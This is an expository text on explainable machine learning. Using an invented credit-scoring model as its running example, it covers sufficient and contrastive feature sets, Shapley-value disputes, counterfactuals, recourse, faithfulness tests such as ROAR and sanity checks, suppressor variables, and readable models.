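The applicant in the invented credit model, r = 3AB + C, has A = B = C = 1. Her missed payment and high credit use bring the score to 3, so {A, B} suffices with or without the move (C). It is her only sufficient set, because the score is at most 1 when either A or B is 0. Changing either A or B alone reverses the refusal. C adds a point to the score but can never affect anyone's decision, because 3AB is always either 0 or 3.

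| Missed payment (A) | High credit use (B) | Decision | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | {A, B} | {A} and {B} |
| Yes | No | Grant | {B} | {B} |
| No | Yes | Grant | {A} | {A} |
| No | No | Grant | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

Every sufficient set in the table must share a feature with every contrastive set for the same applicant. Otherwise, changing the contrastive set could reverse the decision while the sufficient set, which guarantees that decision, stayed fixed. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the stronger result that the sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that overlap every contrastive set, and vice versa. They adapted it from Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore derive all the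 sets of the other.

### Computing the sets

The standard way to find a sufficient set is to start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) looks for an input that matches the case on the features still fixed but gets a different decision. If it finds one, the feature is fixed again; if it proves that none exists, the feature stays free. For the applicant, when A is released, the solver finds someone with no missed payment who gets the loan, so A is fixed again, and B is fixed again for the same reason. When C is released, no such input exists, so C stays free and the sufficient set is {A, B}. When a case has several sufficient sets, the order of release determines which one this method finds.

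The alternative is to compile the classifier, translating it once into a diagram of simple tests that gives the same decision for every input. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use the example of a college that admits people who pass an entrance exam and also have good grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg has poor grades but meets the other conditions. The diagram yields all his sufficient sets in one formula: he passed the exam, and he has either applied before or worked. Computing this formula takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, but the diagram can be enormous.

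Sufficient sets can be uninformative when features are numbers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a decision tree that answers "yes" for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The ordinary method returns only the intervals this person falls into, which are an age of 40 or over and an index of 27 to 30. A more general version finds that either an age of at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with an index of at least 25, would have been enough.

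The time needed to find these sets depends on the type of model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list every contrastive set for a decision tree in polynomial time. For neural networks, each solver query is an NP-complete problem, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, so no known method is fast for every network. An image may also need a separate query for each pixel. The method in that paper starts with a much smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It finds a sufficient set for the smaller network, then enlarges the network in steps until the set is minimal for the original too.

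Other researchers weaken the guarantee by letting each free pixel vary only slightly from its actual value, so the result doesn't cover blacking those pixels out. Boumazouza and colleagues also release many pixels at once. Features that are safe to release separately may not be safe to release together. For the applicant in the last row of the table, A and B are each safe to release, but releasing both allows a refusal. Their program therefore calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another class, and releases a group only if the sum of its limits is too small to overturn the decision. On one traffic-sign network, it produced sets averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, the leading earlier program, took 185 seconds and produced sets averaging 338. The researchers also obtained the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type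 of image network.

Much larger networks are still hard to explain this way. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested one with about 230,000 activations, the units that make a network's calculations nonlinear. With a limit of 60 seconds per question to the solver, the standard procedure took about four hours per handwritten digit and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. The solver ran out of time on all 452, so the procedure kept them without having found a change to any of them that reversed the decision.

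De Palma and colleagues instead put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later questions. This took 1.2 hours per digit and found 207 pixels that completed a reversing change, with another 249 unknown. For small colour photographs, the time fell from about seven hours to 1.8 hours. These figures are averages over only three images per dataset. It is also hard to learn much from a set of several hundred pixels, even if the set is correct.

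Exact methods are more useful for tables with a modest number of columns. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per layer but performed well on medical datasets. The paper's own method expresses explanations as richer logical formulas, some of which take up hundreds of megabytes.

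### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace proof with sampling. An anchor is a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. In a film review, for example, the presence of both "not" and "bad" may virtually guarantee a prediction of "positive". The program draws altered copies z of the input x that still satisfy the rule, and accepts the rule if

P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ

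The researchers call this probability the rule's precision and require it to be at least τ = 0.95. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered copies to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest precision, until precision reaches τ. Because the program estimates precision from samples, the rule meets this threshold only with a chosen level of confidence.

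In the invented lender's population, 20% have missed a payment and 50% have high credit use, independently. An empty rule has a precision of 0.1 for a refusal, because the lender refuses one applicant in ten. Adding the missed payment raises it to 0.5, and then adding high credit use raises it to 1, so the search ends at {A, B}. But if 96% of people with a missed payment also had high credit use, the missed payment alone would meet the precision threshold, even though the lender would still grant loans to the other 4%.

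Anchors often leave out features needed to guarantee the classifier's decision. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a solver to test anchors on five datasets and found that 80.5%, 3.0%, 99.4%, 84.4% and 99.7% of them had this flaw. However, anchors are not meant to provide that guarantee, and some of the solver's counterexamples could not occur in reality. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that explanations from Anchors, LIME and SHAP were correct far more often, though still not always, once the researchers excluded impossible combinations of features.

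### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who use these definitions call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient set. The applicant's move is irrelevant to her refusal, yet its Shapley value for her score is 1, or 0.5 against the population. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones and can be 0 for relevant features. They argued that such mismatches will mislead people. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that any tool based on Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed".

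Defenders can reply that explaining a score differs from explaining a decision. The move raised the applicant's score, which would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates. When the analyst explains the decision, the move correctly gets 0.

This reply works for the move but not for every case. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment and low credit use gets the loan. Low credit use suffices for that decision, so the missed payment is irrelevant. But with the decision as the output (1 for a refusal, 0 for a grant), the Shapley values against the population are 0.2 for the missed payment and −0.3 for the low credit use. Learning of the missed payment first raises the chance of refusal from 0.1 to 0.5, and learning of it after the low credit use changes nothing, so the average is 0.2. That value is correct as a comparison with the population, but the applicant would be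 wrong to conclude that the missed payment counted against her in this decision.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an even starker example with two binary features, both equal to 1. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. Fixing the first feature at 1 therefore determines the output, and changing the second alone has no effect. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Fixing the first feature raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second is not yet fixed, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already fixed. The Shapley value averages these two changes, which cancel out.

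A Shapley value of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a feature had no effect. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the dummy axiom gives 0 to any feature that adds nothing, but doesn't rule out a 0 for a feature that adds something. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that attribution and relevance are different measures. It answers that earlier researchers had recommended Shapley values because a feature with no influence on the prediction would get 0. This is a fair criticism of the recommendation, but it is weaker against an analyst who presents the values as contributions relative to a stated population and doesn't offer them as a test of relevance.

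Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but giving each subset of features the value 1 if it suffices for the decision and 0 if not. The refused applicant's Shapley values are then 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for the high credit use and 0 for the move. For the applicant with low credit use, that feature gets 1 and the others get 0. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses a simpler score, the proportion of sufficient sets that contain the feature. For the refused applicant, these scores are 1, 1 and 0.

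Létoffé and colleagues compared their rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap among the top features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. The choice of score evidently matters in practice, but the comparison can't show which ranking is better because it had no independent standard. Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, had earlier reported a strong correlation between SHAP's results and contrastive explanations.

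### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation identifies the features to change but not their new values. A counterfactual explanation gives the values too. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired decision and x′ ∈ P

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered input, d measures the distance between them, and P is the set of inputs the analyst considers plausible and reachable.

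The choice of distance can change the answer. Suppose a second invented lender looks at income and debt, and an applicant could cross its threshold by earning $3,000 more, by owing $2,000 less, or by a proportionate mixture of the two. If the distance is the total number of dollars changed, the smallest change is to owe $2,000 less. The analyst might instead divide each change by the feature's typical variation among applicants, say $20,000 for income and $5,000 for debt. The distances are then 0.15 for earning more and 0.4 for owing less, so the smallest change is to earn more. With a straight-line distance in dollars, the smallest change is to earn $923 more and owe $1,385 less. If the distance is the number of features changed, the first two options tie.

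The nearest input that reverses the decision may also have values that no real person could have. For an image, it may be an adversarial example, the same picture with changes too faint to see. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey, describes the related risk that a counterfactual depends on an artefact the model has learned rather than on real knowledge. Analysts can require the altered input to resemble past cases, or accept only actual past cases. These restrictions usually make the nearest acceptable input more distant from the original.

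The analyst also has to decide which features may change. Age can only go up, and nobody can undo a payment missed last year. (If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant should contest the decision instead of changing her behaviour.)

In the credit model, removing the missed payment and lowering credit use are equally small changes, since either one alone reverses the decision. The formula doesn't rank one above the other, so a program will return whichever it finds first, and a lender could choose the one that suits it. With more features, many different changes can be equally small. The analyst can show several of them, or ask the applicant which are easiest for her. If she can't remove the missed payment because it is in the past, her only option here is to lower her credit use.

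### Recourse

Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. For the applicant, the advice would be to reduce her credit use, which would lower her score from 4 to 1. This will work only if the lender still uses the same model and threshold when she reapplies, and if following the advice doesn't worsen her other features.

Making more of the suggested changes than necessary can also undo the reversal. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes when Z is true and X and Y are equal. If all three are true, changing X or Y alone reverses the decision, but changing both restores the original decision.

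Even when following the advice gets the applicant approved, she may be no more likely to repay. Suppose that among the invented lender's past borrowers with a missed payment, 30% of those with high credit use defaulted, compared with 10% of those with low use. If the monthly cost of the debt caused the extra defaults, paying down the debt would reduce her risk. If unstable work caused both the borrowing and the defaults, her risk could stay near 30% while the model classified her as safe. The same would happen if she moved the balance to a private loan that the lender couldn't see.

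The model's formula is identical in all these cases, so no search for counterfactuals can tell them apart. The lender would need evidence of what happens to repayment when people reduce their credit use. Without that evidence, the lender may approve people for loans they can't repay. If many borrowers follow the advice and defaults don't fall, low credit use will become a weaker sign of safety, and it may no longer help applicants once the model is retrained.

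## Testing whether a feature explanation is true of the model

An attribution, or a set of features that supposedly settled a case, can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation is true of the model's behaviour. A reader can check an explanation of the invented credit model, r = 3AB + C, against its formula, but a network with millions of parameters is too complex to check this way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we already knew what mattered to such a model, we would not need to estimate feature importance. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the output or the explanation changes as it should.

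### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the score. The tester chooses some changes to the input, compares the predicted fall in the score with the actual fall for each one, and averages the squared differences:

INFD = average over I of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, s the score, φᵢ the attribution of feature i, and I a list of the amounts by which the tester lowers each feature. Lower infidelity is better.

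Suppose the tester sets the refused applicant's three features to 0, one at a time. Occlusion values are the resulting falls in her score (3, 3 and 1), so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values from the all-zero baseline are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and their infidelity is 1.5. But if the tester removes every combination of features, with equal weight, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 1.29 and the occlusion values 2.57. The occlusion values do worse because those for A and B add up to 6, while removing both features lowers the score by only 3.

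Some explanations only name a set R of important features. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes that set, and sufficiency is how far it falls when she removes everything else:

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness is good because the score should depend on the important features. Low sufficiency is good because those features alone should keep the score up. Two candidate explanations for the applicant compare as follows, with removed features set to 0 and the decision coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant.

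| Set | Comprehensiveness, score | Sufficiency, score | Comprehensiveness, decision | Sufficiency, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When the tester measures changes in the score, {A, C} has better comprehensiveness and {A, B} has better sufficiency. Removing A already removes the 3 points from the product, so also removing B changes nothing, while also removing C lowers the score by another point. When the tester measures changes in the decision instead, the two tests no longer rank the sets in opposite orders. Removing either set turns the refusal into a grant, so they tie on comprehensiveness, but {A, B} has better sufficiency because only it keeps the refusal in place by itself.

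A good sufficiency score is much weaker than the guarantee a sufficient set provides, because the tester tries only one replacement for the other features. If she explains a grant instead, counting a grant as 1, even the empty set gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the all-zero applicant also gets the loan.

### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks tests of this kind into three choices. The tester chooses which comparisons to make, meaning which altered inputs to run the model on. She also chooses how to assess each comparison, for instance by the fall in the score or by the gap between the predicted and actual fall. Finally, she chooses how to combine the assessments into one number, usually by averaging but sometimes by computing a correlation.

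They rewrite eight published tests in this form. Infidelity and a related test based on correlation check whether the sizes of the attributions match changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and two similar tests check whether disturbing the important features changes the score. Sufficiency and the remaining two tests check whether the score stays about the same when the important features are kept, or when only the other features are changed.

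To prove that the tests can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes-or-no features and gave three attributions for a case that scores 20. One attribution has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), another has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14). Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

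Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests define different quantities, rather than measuring the same one imperfectly, because their rewritten versions reproduce each test's rankings exactly. More careful measurement would therefore not make the tests agree. The researchers also don't think the tests reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, since all eight use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation.

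Their own account is that "be accurate about the model" is an incomplete instruction. The set {A, B} could mean that the refusal depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness suits the first reading and sufficiency the second, and only the explanation's purpose can settle which reading is right. (They work through the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants.)

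This seems right about the tests Shanklin and colleagues cover, but their claim that everyone shares one idea of faithfulness comes partly from which tests they selected. Their framework only allows tests that compare the scores of a fixed model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation has a different idea of faithfulness, a possibility they mention. They also leave open whether the replacement value for a removed feature is part of what a test means or just a source of measurement error.

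Shanklin and colleagues quote a more pessimistic 2025 study of fidelity metrics by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Deletion tests and unnatural inputs

For images, researchers often test a whole ranking of pixels. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and averages the model's scores along the way, so a lower average is better. An insertion test starts with every pixel removed and restores them in the same order, so a higher average is better.

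Deletion and insertion can conflict, just as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. For the applicant, the order A, B, C gives scores of 1, 1 and 0 under deletion (an average of 0.67) and 0, 3 and 4 under insertion (an average of 2.33). The order A, C, B averages 0.33 under deletion and 1.67 under insertion, so it does better on deletion but worse on insertion.

Blanking out a photograph's important pixels removes information, but it also makes the photograph unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network classified 76.68% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network had failed mainly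 because the images were unfamiliar, and in a deletion test that kind of failure can be mistaken for evidence that the removed pixels were important.

The replacement value also affects which method scores best. Suppose a score is 5u + v, and a case has u = 1 and v = 10. Setting u to 0 lowers the score by 5 and setting v to 0 lowers it by 10, so the best ranking puts v first. If the tester instead lowers each feature by the same small amount, the score falls five times as much for u, so u should come first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a result of this type for all linear models. Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the methods that score best when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient scores best when it is random noise.

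The same thing happens with real networks. When Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, the deletion rankings changed considerably depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. Insertion rankings were more stable, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far from natural, so the test mostly rewarded methods for getting past those images quickly. None of the existing replacements they tried, including plausible content painted in by a model, could both remove the information and keep the image natural. With most of them, the network confidently recognised some class in an image made only of the replacement. The researchers also generated a replacement image for each network that leaves its last internal layer inactive, which improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

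A good score means even less when the developer has trained the method to achieve it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce heat maps for an existing classifier. At each step, their program keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, masks the rest, and adjusts the network to keep the classifier's output close to the original. This effectively maximises the insertion score, and the resulting maps beat those of other methods on average. That is useful if the insertion score is the right target, but it isn't independent evidence that it is, which is presumably why Møller and colleagues also report results on other tests.

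### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to address the problem of unnatural images. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. Then they trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If the method had found the informative pixels, these networks should do badly.

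Before ROAR was used on photographs, it was tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The ranking was the worst possible, with the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

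They then tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than a simple edge detector, which has no access to the model. Averaging the attributions over 15 noisy copies of the image didn't help. Squaring them before averaging, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than random.

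*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the ROAR test on small colour photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and the researchers' own method did much better. Grad-CAM did slightly better than theirs, and they suspected this was because its maps were smoother. When they smoothed their own maps, the two methods performed similarly. The test may therefore slightly favour methods that highlight whole regions, since removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry much the same information.

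ROAR's more serious limitation is that it tests new models, which may use different features from the original. Suppose the invented lender, whose applicants have high credit use exactly when they have missed a payment, uses the formula 3A + C. If the tester removes A and retrains, the new model can use B instead and will be just as accurate. ROAR would make A appear unimportant, although the original formula uses A and not B. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall sharply once every redundant feature is gone, which would show that the group matters but not which member the original model used. ROAR is better suited to comparing how well methods find information in a dataset than to checking the explanation of one applicant's refusal.

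### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the heat maps. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

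In another version of the check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Yet for a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The methods that failed produce maps much like an edge detector's, and an object's outline looks like a sensible explanation whatever the network is doing.

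Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions remained similar. The image stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. But the signs of the attributions changed enough that the correlation between the signed maps fell to around zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomised parameters.

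Passing this check is necessary but proves little. Suppose a tester swaps the credit model for 3BC + A, which also gives the applicant a score of 4. The Shapley values from the all-zero baseline pass because they change from 1.5, 1.5 and 1 to 1, 1.5 and 1.5. Any list of numbers that depended on the formula in some arbitrary way would also pass.

### Agreement between methods

An auditor without a known answer may hope that several methods will agree. Often they don't. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation.)

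Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. For the invented applicant, gradients and occlusion both give 3, 3 and 1, while integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Each pair agrees because its methods treat the product AB alike, so one method's result doesn't confirm the other's. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that methods can all agree and still be wrong, so each method should first give consistent results in related cases. They add that consistency isn't enough on its own. A method that always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent.

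### Known answers and features that cancel noise

Researchers can also generate artificial data so that they know in advance which features are related to the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) did this with images by adding watermarks and changing the lightness, and found that attributions depended far more on low-level visual properties of the test image than on whether a feature was informative for the task.

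However, knowing how the data arose is different from knowing what a model does with them. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the outcome. A suppressor variable can influence the decision even though it is unrelated to the outcome, because it helps the model remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which one feature is a signal plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly.

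Suppose another invented lender wants to know an applicant's lasting debt but has only her January card balance and a record of her holiday spending. The balance includes the holiday spending, which everyone pays off in February and which has nothing to do with default. The best score is therefore the balance minus the holiday spending. If the balance is $7,000 and the holiday spending is $2,000, the score is $5,000. With a zero baseline, the attributions are 7,000 for the balance and −2,000 for the holiday spending.

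These attributions are faithful and would pass an infidelity test, because setting the recorded holiday spending to zero raises the score by exactly 2,000. But they don't show that people who spend more on holidays are safer borrowers. If the applicant spends another $1,000, her balance also rises by $1,000 and the score stays the same.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a more realistic example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may need age to interpret the reading. The weight on a suppressor such as age can also be large. If the noise in an informative feature is four times as large as the noise in a suppressor, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.5, the best linear model gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative feature, with the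 opposite sign.

They list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations as methods that can give importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this may depend on how the analyst fills in missing features. Linear formulas that people can read directly have the same problem. So do deletion tests and ROAR, because removing a useful suppressor makes predictions worse.

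Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attributions cannot reliably help people diagnose models, make discoveries or choose interventions. For example, a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other features. *Feature salience* makes a similar point about watermarks. Its models trained on balanced data, where the watermark carried no information about the label, worked equally well on images with and without watermarks. Correcting these models would have been unnecessary and might have made them worse.

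A defender of attributions can reply that they are supposed to describe the model, and a model that subtracts holiday spending does use it. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to identify the features a model uses. They object to the further conclusions people draw. Their objection doesn't count against attributions as answers to the feature question, but it does mean that an auditor can't tell from a faithful answer alone what a feature is doing in the model.

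*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Under this definition, explanation methods should give importance only to such features. Some newer methods do this under stated conditions by relating the model's output to each feature separately. But the requirement can rule out features that matter only in combination. Suppose each of two features is independently present in half of borrowers, and borrowers default exactly when they have one feature but not both. The two features together determine default, but neither is associated with it alone, so a method that met the requirement would have to give both an importance of 0.

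### What an attribution cannot reveal

An applicant may not be able to tell from even a correctly computed attribution what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose two models score risk using only income, and both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of $0. The first model's score rises steadily, reaching 2 at $50,000, and continues to rise. The second model's score rises to 3 at $40,000, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 2 at $50,000. For someone earning $50,000, any attribution that adds up to the difference from the baseline score gives income a value of 2 under both models, so she can't tell from it whether earning a little more would raise or lower her score.

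Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete, so that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, so that a model which simply adds up separate functions of each feature gets the separate attributions for those functions. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. The theorem assumes that:

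- the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value (the researchers say that a feature with more than a few distinct values would also do);
- the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes that the user cares about;
- the possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow simple connected straight lines outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

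Now suppose a user looks at the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant, such as a rising or a falling score. Call her worst-case chance of recognising a falling score her sensitivity, and her worst-case chance of recognising a rising score her specificity. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and says "falling" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already add up to 1. As in the income example, the proof fixes the model's behaviour near the applicant, then adjusts it far away until the attribution has any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution.

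This is a worst-case result, and explanations of trained models might be more reliable. The researchers checked this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

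The theorem has limits that matter in practice. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Running the model on many altered inputs also works if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

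A Shapley value was never meant to be a slope, and the theorem doesn't show that the values are wrong as comparisons with a baseline. But people read them as predictions of what happens when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the invented credit model, because the model's features can only be 0 or 1. But in this model too, the Shapley value of the missed payment differs from the effect of removing it.

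*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for models trained on correlated features, no ranking that puts every pair of features in order can be both faithful and stable. At the lender where A and B always coincide, for example, 3A + C and 3B + C are equally accurate. A faithful ranking puts A above B for the first formula and B above A for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. An auditor can avoid the conflict by allowing ties, or by accepting that the explanation may change when the lender retrains.

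### A test sequence for an auditor

Developers can also produce explanations that hide a model's faults, so an auditor should run her own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. There is no standard procedure, but she could proceed as follows.

1. Write down what the explanation claims. "The refusal depends on A and B", "A and B are enough for the refusal" and "A added 1.5 points compared with this baseline" need different tests. She should also record whether the claim is about the score or the decision.
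2. Run the model on the changes that the claim is about. With a handful of yes-or-no features she can try every combination. With more, she can still test the particular changes that the applicant or the regulator cares about.
3. Try the explanation method on a formula she has written herself, using data like the lender's. The data should include two features that nearly duplicate each other and one suppressor, so that she learns how the method treats them.
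4. Replace the model's parameters with random values and recompute the explanation. If it hardly changes, she should discard the method. This requires access to the model itself, which a lender may have to grant.
5. Compute the test score that fits the claim, such as comprehensiveness for dependence or infidelity for amounts, and compare it with the score of randomly chosen explanations. She should repeat this with at least two realistic replacement values and report any change in the ranking.
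6. Check whether each important feature is associated with default in the lender's past data, alone and in combination with others. If a feature has no association of its own, she needs to find out whether the model is using it to correct another one before she calls it a sign of risk.

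## Finding out what the parts of a model compute

A faithful attribution may not show how the model calculates its score. Anyone can read the credit model's calculation from its formula, r = 3AB + C. Developers can also train a real classifier whose calculation people can read. If the classifier is a neural network, researchers have to work out what its parts compute by examining them and changing them.

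### Readable models

A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that an algorithm produced to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. The model adds one point for each of four facts about earlier arrests and youth, and subtracts one if the person is 40 or over. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and 4 to 95.3%.

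A rule list is a short series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The algorithm behind it, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

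With λ = 0.01, the list includes an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Additive models are more flexible. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives their general form:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for one feature, so an applicant could use the income curve to see what her income adds to her score. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model that can also include terms for selected pairs of features.

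Rudin argues that important decisions call for models like these. She objects to training a black box, a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. A simpler model that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. Even when the predictions match, the simpler model may use different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

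This argument is strong against simplified copies of a model but weaker against a sufficient set, which can be exactly true of one decision without reproducing the whole model.

Readable models also make mistakes easier to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. Rudin reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida.

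### The accuracy debate

Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as others, at least on tables of meaningful features, though many people assume otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data.

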